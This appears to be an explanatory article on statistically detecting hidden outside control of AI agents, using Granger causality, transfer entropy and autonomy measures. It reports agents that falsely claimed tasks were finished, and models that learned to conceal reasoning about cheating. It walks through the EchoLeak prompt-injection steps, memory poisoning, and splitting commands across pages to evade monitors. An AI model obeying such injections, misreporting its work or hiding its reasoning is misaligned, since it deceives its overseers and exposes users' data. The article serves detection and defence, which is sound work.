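# Detecting hidden external control behind an apparently autonomous AI agent

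## What it means for an agent's behaviour to come from inside it

Detecting hidden external control of an AI agent means working out, from the traces the agent leaves, whether an outside person, text or program is steering it without the observer's knowledge. AI agents send email, change code and publish articles under their own account names. An action that looks like the agent's choice may have started with a sentence on a web page, another agent, or someone who has the account's password. The statistical tools for distinguishing the agent's own choices from outside control come mostly from other fields. Neuroscientists estimate which brain region drives another from recordings of both, and network forensics specialists match streams of internet traffic to find a machine that relays another's commands. All such tools compare what comes from inside a system with what comes from outside it,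 so anyone using them must first decide where the agent ends.

### What an agent is and what shapes its actions

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, memory and some freedom to choose its next action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the loop as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. Ordinary software called the harness runs the loop. It assembles the text the model receives, carries out the tool calls the model writes, and feeds the results back in. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the agent and can instruct it.

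In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail what goes into a single action by an agent. They ran agents on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, gave them email and chat accounts, and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. Each agent ran on a model with weights, the numbers fixed by training. On every turn the harness added the operator's instructions, a handful of plain text files that set out the agent's persona and working rules. Other files held its memory, which consisted of a curated long-term record and daily logs. The agent could edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions. It also received the results of tool calls and messages from people and other agents. A turn could also start on a timer, either a heartbeat that prompted the agent every 30 minutes by default to run through a checklist, or a job scheduled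 for a set time.

An agent's behaviour also depends partly on chance. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs.

Apart from the weights and the random draw, nearly everything on this list reaches the model as content in a single context. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the security problem to the model treating any part of its prompt as a potential instruction, whoever wrote it. The word "autonomous" can also overstate how independently agents act. Humans initiated most of the actions that Shapira and colleagues recorded, and the agents rarely used their timers to pursue a goal unprompted, though faulty scheduling software may explain some of that.

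### Where the boundary runs

Whether an action came from inside an agent depends on what counts as inside. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that measuring a system's agency makes no sense until that boundary is chosen. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on the activity. The choice of boundary also affects what counts as the source of an action. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the wall does in a sense fall, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. An analyst who leaves the ball out of the causal model will miss this.

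A software agent has at least three plausible boundaries. The boundary could enclose the model alone, the deployed agent (the model with its harness, files and timers), or the deployed agent together with its operator. Three imagined cases show how much this choice affects whether behaviour counts as coming from inside the agent.

Whether an action comes from inside an agent depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn. Suppose an operator writes a schedule in May telling the agent to answer comments on a code project every Monday at seven, and in June the agent answers one with nobody at the keyboard. The prompt that triggered the answer came from outside the model, but the action came from inside the deployed agent if the timer and the schedule count as parts of it. An observer would have to look back to May to see the operator's influence.

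Suppose that the agent reads a stranger's web page and saves to memory an instruction from it to copy the weekly report to a particular address. Weeks later, the agent does so. Every immediate cause of that action lies within the deployed agent, and the agent's own past predicts the action very well. But the instruction came from outside before it was stored inside, so a boundary around the agent needs a starting date as well as a location. Microsoft's security researchers reported real attempts to plant such memories in February 2026. In 60 days of email traffic, they found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that tried to make AI assistants remember a firm as a trusted source, many of them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Where an attempt succeeds, the assistant afterwards treats the planted line as the user's own preference.

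In the last case, a person logs in to the agent's account and types a post, and no model runs. An observer who sees only the account has drawn the agent's boundary around it, perhaps without noticing, and will credit the agent with a post it didn't write. If the person is the operator, the post counts as internal under the widest boundary, which includes the operator.

Even when a system's complete wiring is known, it can be hard to tell whether its behaviour comes from inside it. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within*, evolved simulated agents to catch or avoid falling blocks. Each agent had at most eight on-off nodes, which were sensors, motors and hidden nodes that could hold memory. The study traced the causes of each movement back through the nodes for up to fifteen steps, or until only sensors remained. Often the immediate cause was a sensor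 and a hidden node acting jointly, so it was neither wholly internal nor wholly external. Removing a sensor and making the task harder both required more use of memory, but one step further back, the first change raised the causal strength of the hidden nodes and the second lowered it. No one can carry out this exhaustive calculation on a large language model.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. This may be a fair worry about whether something is an agent at all, but it matters much less in an investigation. Once investigators fix the boundary and the starting date, whether a given influence crossed that boundary after that date is a matter of fact. Two investigators who draw the boundary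 differently can still agree about every event.

The most useful boundary for an investigator is the one around the deployed agent. The operator, other agents, websites and anyone with a stolen password are outside it. Abel and colleagues note that a random-number generator can fall on either side of such a boundary; placing it inside keeps ordinary variation between runs from looking like interference. With this boundary, an operator's instructions are external control, though they are usually open and legitimate. Hidden external control is steering by a source that the observer does not see, or that has no authority to steer the agent. Authority here means the right to decide what the agent does, as distinct from the power to affect it.

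### Three kinds of hidden control

Prompt injection is the best documented kind. Someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the instructions redirect its actions. EchoLeak, which researchers at the company Aim Security found in January 2025, worked this way against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and files. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the steps:

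1. The attacker emails an employee. The wording resembles a request to a human colleague, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question, and Copilot's search pulls the email into the model's context alongside internal documents.
3. Following the email, Copilot writes an answer containing an image whose web address has confidential data encoded in it. A second filter removes ordinary links but misses the variant notation that the attacker chose.
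4. The chat window fetches the image automatically, through a Microsoft Teams service on its list of permitted sites, and the data reach the attacker without a click.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it. Anyone reading the visible conversation would have seen an employee's question, an answer and a broken image, and the employee would have seemed to be the only person giving instructions. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before it was made public on 11 June, and knew of no customers attacked through it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

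Other agents can also steer an agent. In an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash persuaded it to co-write a "constitution" for its chat server and keep a link to the document in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and added "holidays" with special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with other agents without being asked. An audit of Ash's memory file alone would have found an unchanged link. On a larger scale, Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes posts that the security firm placed on Moltbook, a social network for agents. In under a week, visits to the link in those posts came from more than 1,000 distinct internet addresses, and some agents republished versions of the posts.

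The remaining kind is a covert human operator, who closely directs the agent or writes in its place while the account presents the result as the agent's own work. Zenity Labs found that an operator on Moltbook can dictate a post word for word. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) documents a disputed case from the target's side. Scott Shambaugh had turned down code that an agent called MJ Rathbun offered to the plotting library matplotlib, and the account then published an attack on him. The operator came forward anonymously and denied having ordered or read it. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that there was no agent at all. These are the judgements of one person involved in the dispute, but they are explicit and separate the competing explanations.

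### What an investigator can see

Four kinds of evidence bear on such cases, and they sit in different hands.

| Evidence | What it contains | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | When the account posted, replied or changed code | Anyone, for public actions; the platform, for the rest |
| Network traffic | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much | The operator's network, the hosting company, the services at either end |
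| Transcripts | Prompts, memory files, tool calls, the model's written reasoning | The operator and the model provider; tool providers keep their own logs |
| Internal activity | The numerical state inside the model as it runs | The provider, for a closed model; anyone able to run it, for a model with public weights |

Outsiders mostly see the kind of evidence in the table's first row. In the Rathbun case, they had the agent's public activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, which showed a continuous 59-hour stretch of work with the attack published eight hours in. Shambaugh reads this as good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't rule out a short message from the operator in the seventh hour. One company's records might not have settled the matter either, because the operator said they had switched between models from several providers so that no single company saw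 everything the agent was doing.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, complain that public incident databases omit information investigators need, such as the agent's written reasoning or its browser history. They want developers and deployers to keep these records and release them to investigators on request. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that a deployer's logs may reveal more about how a tool changes the agent's overall behaviour, while a tool provider's logs may reveal more about the tool's own effects. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the authentication tokens behind each tool call to the list, since they help trace who had permission for what. However, a valid token doesn't show who composed the request.

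Where monitoring takes place matters as much as what it records. ShadowLeak, an attack related to EchoLeak that targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, sent stolen data out from the service's own servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the victim's browser and the monitoring software on company machines could therefore have missed the theft entirely. Transcripts can also be misleading. Several agents in *Agents of Chaos* reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise, and Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that penalising a model for reasoning openly about cheating can teach it to conceal that reasoning.

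### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

Even complete records can be used to answer only some questions. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels. Observational questions are about the probability of Y when one sees X, written P(y | x). Interventional questions are about the probability of Y when one sets X oneself, written P(y | do(x)). Counterfactual questions are about how probable y would have been if X had been x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened, written P(yₓ | x′, y′).

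An invented example with two agents, A and B, shows how much the answers can differ. In a randomly chosen half of all hours, a hidden operator prompts both agents. In those hours, B posts a message with probability 0.9 and A sends an email with probability 0.9, independently of each other. In the remaining hours, each probability is 0.1. B's messages have no effect on A.

An observer who cannot see the operator finds that A sends an email in 82% of the hours in which B posts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and in only 18% of the others, so B seems to be steering A. An investigator who switches B's messages on and off at random finds that A sends an email in 50% of hours either way. In a particular hour when B posted and A sent its email, A would certainly have sent it even if B had stayed silent, because nothing in A's decision depended on B.

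The experiment alone could not have established that last answer, because it would also have produced 50% and 50% if B's message had triggered the email in half of the hours and suppressed it in the other half. In that case, B's message would have determined whether the email was sent. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem, restated in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025), is the general result that two causal models can agree on everything at one level and still differ at a higher one. Pearl writes that interventional questions cannot be answered by passive observation "regardless of how big the data".

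Observation can reveal more when combined with sound assumptions about what causes what. If the investigator had logged the operator's prompts and known that nothing else drove both agents, averaging A's behaviour over prompted and unprompted hours would have given the correct 50% without any experiment (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1). But when control is hidden, the operator's prompts are missing from the log. Software still has one advantage over medicine. Pearl remarks that nobody can re-run a drug trial on the same patients as if they had never taken the drug, but an investigator with an agent's saved state can at least try something close to that.

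### False alarms and base rates

Any test for hidden control will sometimes flag an agent that nobody is steering. The false positive rate is the share of these agents that the test flags, and the base rate is the share of all tested agents that are under hidden control. People tend to neglect the base rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) shows why this matters with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber people who have the disease.

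Axelsson then imagined a computer site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one innocent record in 100,000 raises about 30 alarms, two thirds of them genuine. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are genuine, and the person on duty soon stops checking them.

How often an accusation of covert control is right depends on how common covert control is. For example, a test might catch 90% of covertly controlled agents and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. If 100 out of 10,000 agents are covertly controlled, the test flags 90 of them and 495 others, so about 15% of its accusations are right. If 5,000 are covertly controlled, about 95% of its accusations are right.

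Nobody knows how often agents act on instructions planted in web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins to measure how common these instructions are. Google's researchers also scanned the web for them in *AI threats in the wild* (2026), but got an "overwhelming number of false positive detections", mostly research papers and security articles that quoted injections to explain them. Such scans count planted instructions, which an agent may read without acting on them.

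## Measuring influence by prediction with Granger causality and transfer entropy

If an outside source steers an agent, the source's past actions should help predict what the agent does next. Economists and neuroscientists measure this improvement in prediction in two ways. Granger causality measures it as a fall in prediction error, and transfer entropy measures it as a fall in uncertainty. Both need only a record of what the source and the agent did over time, so an investigator can use them on an account they can watch but not experiment on. But both work worst when the record omits an important source, which is normal when control is hidden.

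### Granger causality

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a series X, the number of messages a suspect account sends each hour, influences a series Y, the number of messages an agent sends. The investigator fits two linear regressions. One predicts Y from Y's own past, and the other predicts Y from the past of both series. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, give the standard measure as the natural logarithm of a ratio:

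F(X→Y) = ln(variance of the error without X's past / variance of the error with X's past)

If X's past does not improve the prediction of Y, the two errors are equal and F is zero. If the investigator has also recorded a third series Z, both regressions include Z's past, and the result is the conditional Granger causality F(X→Y | Z). Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) note in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* that this equals the Granger causality from X and Z together to Y, minus that from Z alone to Y.

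For a small example, measure both series as deviations from their averages. Let X be a fresh random number each hour with variance 1, and let the agent follow the rule

Yₜ = 0.5 Yₜ₋₁ + Xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where e is random noise, also with variance 1. Someone who knows both pasts can predict everything except the noise, so the error variance is 1. Someone who knows only Y's past cannot foresee the contribution from X either, and the error variance is 2. F(X→Y) is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69. In the other direction F is zero, because nothing in Y's past helps to predict a fresh random number.

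With real data, the estimate is almost never exactly zero. For long records of unconnected series, the estimate scaled by the record's length follows a chi-squared distribution, so the investigator can calculate how often an unconnected source would score as high by chance. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is still only evidence about prediction.

### Transfer entropy

The physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced transfer entropy in 2000. It uses entropy, written H, which measures how uncertain a variable is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The transfer entropy from X to Y is the uncertainty about Y's next state given Y's past, minus the uncertainty that remains once X's past is known too:

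T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ | Y's past) − H(Yₜ | Y's past, X's past)

This difference is the conditional mutual information I(Yₜ ; X's past | Y's past), the information that Yₜ and X's past share when Y's past is already known.

In a simple example, account A tosses a fair coin each hour to decide whether to post. Agent B copies A's previous choice nine times in ten and otherwise does the opposite. B's past choices don't help predict its next one, so the uncertainty about that choice is 1 bit. Knowing A's previous choice reduces it to 0.47 bits. The transfer entropy from A to B, T(A→B), is the difference, 0.53 bits. T(B→A) is zero because B's choices don't help predict A's coin tosses.

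When all the variables are jointly Gaussian (normally distributed), Granger causality is twice the transfer entropy, or F = 2T, because the entropy of a Gaussian variable with variance v is ½ ln(2πe v). The difference between two such entropies is therefore half the natural logarithm of the ratio of their variances, which gives T in nats. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) uses logarithms to base 2, which give the first example a transfer entropy of ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit.

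When the data are not Gaussian, Granger causality above zero still implies transfer entropy above zero, but transfer entropy can be above zero when Granger causality is zero, because linear regression misses nonlinear relationships. Transfer entropy doesn't assume a form for the relationship, but it needs a lot of data. *Nearest-Neighbours Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information* (2024) treats transfer entropy as the ideal measure given unlimited data, and Granger causality as its practical approximation.

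### When the real source is missing from the record

Granger's own definition was much stricter than the regressions. According to *Qualitative Approximations to Causality*, it compared predictions made with and without X given "all the information in the universe" up to that moment. In practice, researchers use only the data they recorded, so readers can easily assume that the analysis has accounted for all common causes when it has accounted for only the recorded ones.

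In the earlier example, a hidden operator prompted two agents in the same hour, with no delay between them. Looking at the order of events would expose this case. If the operator decides afresh each hour, neither agent's past helps to predict the other's next move, so both transfer entropies are zero.

A small change in timing defeats this safeguard. Suppose the operator tosses a fair coin each hour and tells both agents whether to post. A acts one hour after the toss, and B, which checks for instructions less often, acts two hours after it. Each obeys nine times in ten, and neither reads the other's posts. B's choice then matches A's choice of the hour before with probability 0.82, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example. Knowing A's past reduces the uncertainty about B from 1 bit to 0.68 bits, so T(A→B) is 0.32 bits, while T(B→A) is zero.

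An observer would see A act first, B follow, and no sign of influence in the other direction, but silencing A would not change any of B's posts. Granger causality has the same problem. If the operator's instructions and each agent's noise are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, using A's past to help predict B reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.5, and F(A→B) is about 0.29. The direction of the apparent influence depends only on the delays, so if B acted after one hour and A after two, B would seem to drive A.

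As before, a log of the operator's instructions would solve the problem, because the transfer entropy conditioned on those instructions is zero. A simulation in the documentation of FieldTrip, a toolbox for analysing brain recordings, shows how conditioning distinguishes a source that drives two others at different delays from a chain in which each drives the next. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) finds that in tree-shaped networks, transfer entropy without proper conditioning suggests many links that do not exist.

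Without such a log, a high score between two accounts may still be a useful lead. If the activity of each account helps predict the other's and the two have no visible contact, they may share an operator, but they may just as well share a news feed or a time zone.

### Stable statistics, sampling, lags and data

Even if the investigator has recorded every relevant variable, the usual methods also require the statistics to stay the same throughout the record, and an agent's statistics seldom do so for long. For example, suppose the operators of two unconnected agents happen to upgrade them in the same week. Each agent posts at random in 10% of hours before the upgrade and 90% afterwards. If an analyst pools equal stretches from the two periods and uses one hour of history, the transfer entropy is about 0.09 bits in each direction, even though it is zero within either period.

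A common check for what chance alone would produce makes this worse. Analysts shuffle the source's record many times and recalculate the score each time. Shuffling spreads A's busy hours evenly over both periods, which destroys the shared jump in activity along with any real influence. The shuffled scores come out near zero, so the spurious 0.09 bits look highly significant. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with this failure in agents that learn by trial and error, whose behaviour keeps changing as they learn.

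The record must also be frequent enough to capture the influence. Suppose A tosses a coin every minute, B copies A one minute later, and C copies B a minute after that. A log with an entry every minute gives a transfer entropy of 1 bit from A to B and from B to C. A log with an entry every second minute gives zero for both, because the states that carried the influence fell between entries. It also gives 1 bit from A to C, even after conditioning on B, so A seems to steer C directly. Averaging over time can mislead in similar ways, according to *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*. Barnett and Seth, in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, focus on the real links that sparse sampling hides. An agent may read a message and act on it within seconds, and hourly counts would put both events in the same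 row.

The result also depends on the lag, or how far back the history goes. Suppose B repeats its own choice from two hours earlier nine times in ten, and A copies B after an hour. With one hour of B's history in the calculation, T(A→B) is 0.53 bits, so A appears to influence B, because A's last choice is a copy of the one B is likely to repeat. With two hours of B's history, the score is zero. Using too short a history for the source causes the analysis to miss real influence. For example, an analysis that looks back only a day would miss the effect of the planted memory described earlier, which an agent acts on weeks after reading a web page.

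Longer histories require more data. If an analyst records only whether each agent posted each hour and uses three hours of history for each agent, there are 64 possible histories. Four weeks contain 672 hours, or about ten per history. The large-sample test in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (2012) implies that two unconnected agents that each post at random in half of all hours would then have an estimated transfer entropy of about 0.06 bits on average. About one such pair in twenty would have an estimate above 0.08 bits. With six hours of history for each agent, there are 4,096 possible histories, most of which would never occur in four weeks.

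Even when all these conditions hold, both measures can miss complete control. If an operator orders a post at seven every morning, the agent's own past predicts its posts perfectly, so the operator's past adds nothing to the prediction and both measures give zero. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* lists such deterministic behaviour among the known failures of Granger causality, and warns that the signal is weak in any system with little randomness. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* covers a related problem, in which correlation lowers the score of a real influence.

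### Two coins and the critique of transfer entropy

Some influences disappear when an analyst examines sources one at a time. The standard example uses the logical operation XOR, "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Let X and Y be fair coins tossed afresh at every step, and let the next state of Z be their XOR:

| X now | Y now | Z next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
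| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Knowing X alone leaves Z equally likely to be 0 or 1, and so does knowing Y alone. Each coin by itself therefore gives 0 bits about Z, while the two together give 1 bit, which fully determines Z. Granger causality finds no influence even with both coins in the regression, because no weighted sum of the two predicts Z better than a constant guess.

An attacker could hide a yes-or-no command by splitting it between two web pages, so that each page looks random and only an agent that reads and combines both recovers the command. A monitor that scored one source at a time would find nothing. It could test combinations of sources instead, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Among 100 sources there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

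*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) uses this example and a similar one to argue that transfer entropy does not measure the flow of information. The similar example has only two series, X and Y, and Y's next state is the XOR of their current states. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, which could be misread as X sending Y one bit per step. The bit comes from the two pasts together, since either one alone gives 0 bits about Y's next state. An analyst could credit it to either series, depending on which past entered the calculation first.

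They argue that the underlying mistake is to think of conditioning as subtraction. Conditioning on Y's past removes information that X and Y both carry, but it also adds information that exists only in the two together, which they call synergistic. Transfer entropy is thus the sum of what X uniquely provides and what X and Y provide only together. In their view, only the unique part should be called flow, and in 2015 there was no generally accepted way to measure it. A later proposal, intrinsic transfer entropy, leaves out the synergy. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) calculates both quantities in a study of spiral waves and treats any difference between them as a sign of synergy.

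James and colleagues don't object to transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty, so their two-series example is largely an objection to the word "transfer". The example still matters when an agent's response to a message depends on what is already in its memory, because transfer entropy then attributes their joint effect to the message alone. The three-series example is more serious because a search through pairs misses an influence that fully determines the outcome.

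### The dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have used Granger causality heavily for years, but they disagree about what it has taught them. In a 2017 critique in *PNAS*, Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon argued that the usual calculation gives unreliable estimates, and that even a perfect estimate leaves out much of what neuroscientists want to know.

The unreliability comes from fitting the two regressions separately. Even when a few lags can describe the whole system exactly, predicting one series from its own past may require infinitely many. Using few lags biases the estimate, while using many makes it vary widely between samples. Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, repeated the simulation behind this claim, in which one signal drives a second and the second drives a third. They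 confirmed the bias with 3 lags and the large variability with 20. They then obtained accurate estimates by fitting a single model of the whole system and deriving the smaller model from it mathematically.

*Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2018) reported the same improvement across 10,000 simulated records and noted that such methods were available years before the critique. *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al* (Stokes and Purdon, 2017) accepted that a single fit avoids the problem, but added that many analysts still fit the two models separately, probably without knowing the risk.

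Neither side changed its view of what the measure means. Granger causality depends on the sender and the connection, but not on the receiver's own dynamics. The rule given earlier, Yₜ = 0.5 Yₜ₋₁ + Xₜ₋₁ + eₜ, shows why this might matter. F(X→Y) is ln 2 whether 0.5 is replaced by 0 or by 0.9, but the total effect of a message on the agent's later activity differs. With 0, a message of size 1 affects only one step, so its total effect is 1. With 0.9, the effect lingers and adds up to 10.

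Stokes and Purdon consider this incompatible with the aim of explaining observed activity. In one of their simulations, changing the receiver's natural rhythm between 10, 30 and 50 cycles per second did not change the measured causality. Barnett and colleagues reply that Granger causality is meant to measure directed information flow, their term for a statistical dependence between signals, and was never meant to describe a mechanism. They say researchers who want the mechanism should fit a model of the circuit. Stokes and Purdon doubt that people keep this distinction in mind when they interpret results.

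Both positions are reasonable, and for hidden control the choice between them depends on the question. The receiver's dynamics hardly matter for detecting whether a channel carries any influence at all, but they matter a great deal for determining how much of an agent's conduct a controller is responsible for, which a Granger score cannot do. Stokes and Purdon's critics also acknowledge that the method has other weaknesses. In a short letter, *Misunderstandings regarding the application of Granger causality in neuroscience*, Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017) list the "real problems" as statistics that change over time, nonlinearity, outside influences, noise and sampling.

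### A test on a microprocessor

Researchers can rarely check a Granger analysis of a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and early games consoles. Other engineers had photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors, so a simulator could reproduce the state of each transistor. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours and applied standard neuroscience methods to recordings from the simulation.

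For the Granger analysis, they averaged transistor switching within each of five regions, much as an electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons. They split the recordings for each game into 100 one-millisecond trials, tried histories of 1 to 31 steps, and chose 20 using a standard criterion that balances fit against complexity. They then tested whether activity in one region helped predict activity in another, conditioning on the remaining regions.

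The analysis correctly found that the decoder, which interprets instructions, affects the status bits, and that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results. But it also found communication during *Donkey Kong* between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording concluded that the method gave limited insight into how the chip works.

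The test was harsh in some respects. The processor is deterministic, which is a known difficulty for Granger causality. All its parts follow a common clock, and averaging over regions hides most of what individual transistors do. The study therefore does not show which broken assumption produced which error. Still, software agents also run on timers and follow highly nonlinear rules, and an outside observer of an agent has much poorer data than Jonas and Kording had.

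They also intervened, forcing each transistor permanently on and checking whether the games still started. For 186 transistors, this stopped only one of the three games. These were true causal effects, but calling one of these a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" would be absurd, since it performs some simple operation that the other games did not need. Real nervous systems are harder still to analyze because they compensate for disturbances. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses a neural circuit in which the mechanisms that keep it working also caused a Granger analysis to fail.

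### Turning an agent's record into a time series

Investigators have to convert an agent's record into numbers at regular intervals, the form in which brain recordings already arrive. The simplest series records, for each hour or turn, whether the agent did a particular thing, such as send an email or edit its memory. A second series records whether the suspected source sent a message. Investigators can count steps in turns instead of hours, so that a message and the response to it fall in successive steps however quickly the agent works. With access to internal logs, they can keep separate series for messages, memory, tool calls and code execution, as the monitoring system *CASPIAN* (2026) does.

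Such series record when an agent acted but not what it wrote, which is often what matters. To include the content, analysts can turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Barrett and colleagues extend Granger causality to lists of numbers by replacing each error variance with the determinant of a covariance matrix, which measures how large a region the errors occupy. But if each embedding has 1,000 numbers, predicting the next one from the last requires a million coefficients, and adding a source requires a million more. A few thousand turns are too few to estimate them reliably. Analysts can shrink the embeddings first, but this may remove important details. For example, changing one account number in an email barely changes its meaning, so the smaller embeddings may not reflect the change.

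Estimating transfer entropy from words is even harder. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word sequences, and whole messages rarely recur, so there are too few repeats to estimate reliably how often one message follows another. *The quoter model* (2017) notes that joint probabilities are difficult to estimate from social media posts and instead uses cross-entropy, which predicts one person's words directly from another's past text.

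Language models offer a newer way around the problem because they can assign probabilities to text that nobody has written before. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) uses these probabilities to define semantic transfer entropy. A language model calculates how probable a user's next post is given the discussion so far, then repeats the calculation with the suspected source's posts masked. If the log probability were −200 nats with the source's posts visible and −212 nats with them masked, they would have supplied 12 nats, or about 17 bits, of information about the user's post. Averaging this difference over many posts gives the estimate of transfer entropy.

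The result depends on how well the model predicts. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) gives an idea of the error in a related calculation with older language models. The estimated mutual information was 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and about 55 bits for sentences paired with their translations. Randomly shuffled pairs, which should share no information, had estimates of −2.4 and −2.6 bits, although true mutual information can never be negative. Errors of that size hardly matter for translations, but they could hide a faint influence on an agent, such as a nudge towards one supplier.

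Predicting with a better language model would not establish causation either. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a 2026 study, models the influence between people and chatbots in the chat logs of users who had experienced delusions, because an experiment would have been unethical. It describes dependence over time as necessary for causal influence but insufficient to establish it. If Granger causality is the test of that dependence, "necessary" is slightly too strong, because the test can miss real influence, as in the examples of the operator's daily prompt and the two coins. In *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, Bai (2025) argues that language models predict text by a form of Granger inference, which would place their predictions on the observational level of Pearl's hierarchy.

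Text from a source can also predict an agent's output very well when nothing is wrong. An email makes an assistant's sentences far more probable whether the assistant faithfully summarises the email or obeys an instruction hidden in it. Semantic transfer entropy could be high in both cases, so a high value alone would not distinguish an agent that used the email as information from one that followed instructions in it.

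## Measuring autonomy by how well a system predicts itself

Granger causality and transfer entropy measure how much a particular source adds to the prediction of an agent's behaviour, so an investigator can use them only with a suspected source in mind. An investigator without one can instead measure how much the agent's own past adds. Researchers in artificial life, a field that studies simple simulated organisms, have proposed measures of autonomy along these lines. The behaviour of an agent that nobody steers ought to depend largely on its own earlier states. However, an agent that copies a steady controller can score just as high, because its past also predicts its future.

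### G-autonomy

Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, counted a system as autonomous if its own past improves the prediction of its future beyond what a set of external variables provides. The measure, G-autonomy, again compares two regressions. One predicts the agent's series X from the past of the external variables Z, and the other uses the past of both Z and X:

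G-autonomy of X given Z = ln(variance of the error without X's past / variance of the error with X's past)

For example, suppose an agent's hourly activity follows the rule Xₜ = 0.5 Xₜ₋₁ + eₜ, where the noise e has variance 1, and nothing outside affects it. X then has a variance of 1.33, predicting X from its own past leaves an error variance of 1, and G-autonomy is ln 1.33, or about 0.29. With a coefficient of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the variance of X is 5.26 and G-autonomy is 1.66. The second agent scores almost six times as high because its activity changes more slowly, even though neither agent is externally controlled, so G-autonomy is largely a measure of persistence.

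*Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), a later paper, tested the measure on simulated predators and prey and reported that evolutionary adaptation increased G-autonomy in this model.

Scoring one variable at a time can fail when a system keeps the same information in two places. Barrett and colleagues imagine a self-driven variable, X₁, and add a duplicate, X₂. X₂'s past contains everything in X₁'s past, so if an analyst counts X₂ as external, the G-autonomy of X₁ falls to zero. The two variables are still autonomous as a pair. Barrett and colleagues therefore extend the measure to groups of variables, using determinants as they did for Granger causality. An analyst could easily mistake a duplicate for an external variable when studying a deployed agent. If a feed instantly reposts everything the agent writes and the analyst records the feed as an outside source,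 the agent will seem to have no autonomy.

### Two information measures that can disagree

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed measures that do not assume linear relationships. Let S be the system's current state, S′ its next state and E the state of the environment. The two measures are

A* = I(S′; S)

A = I(S′; S | E)

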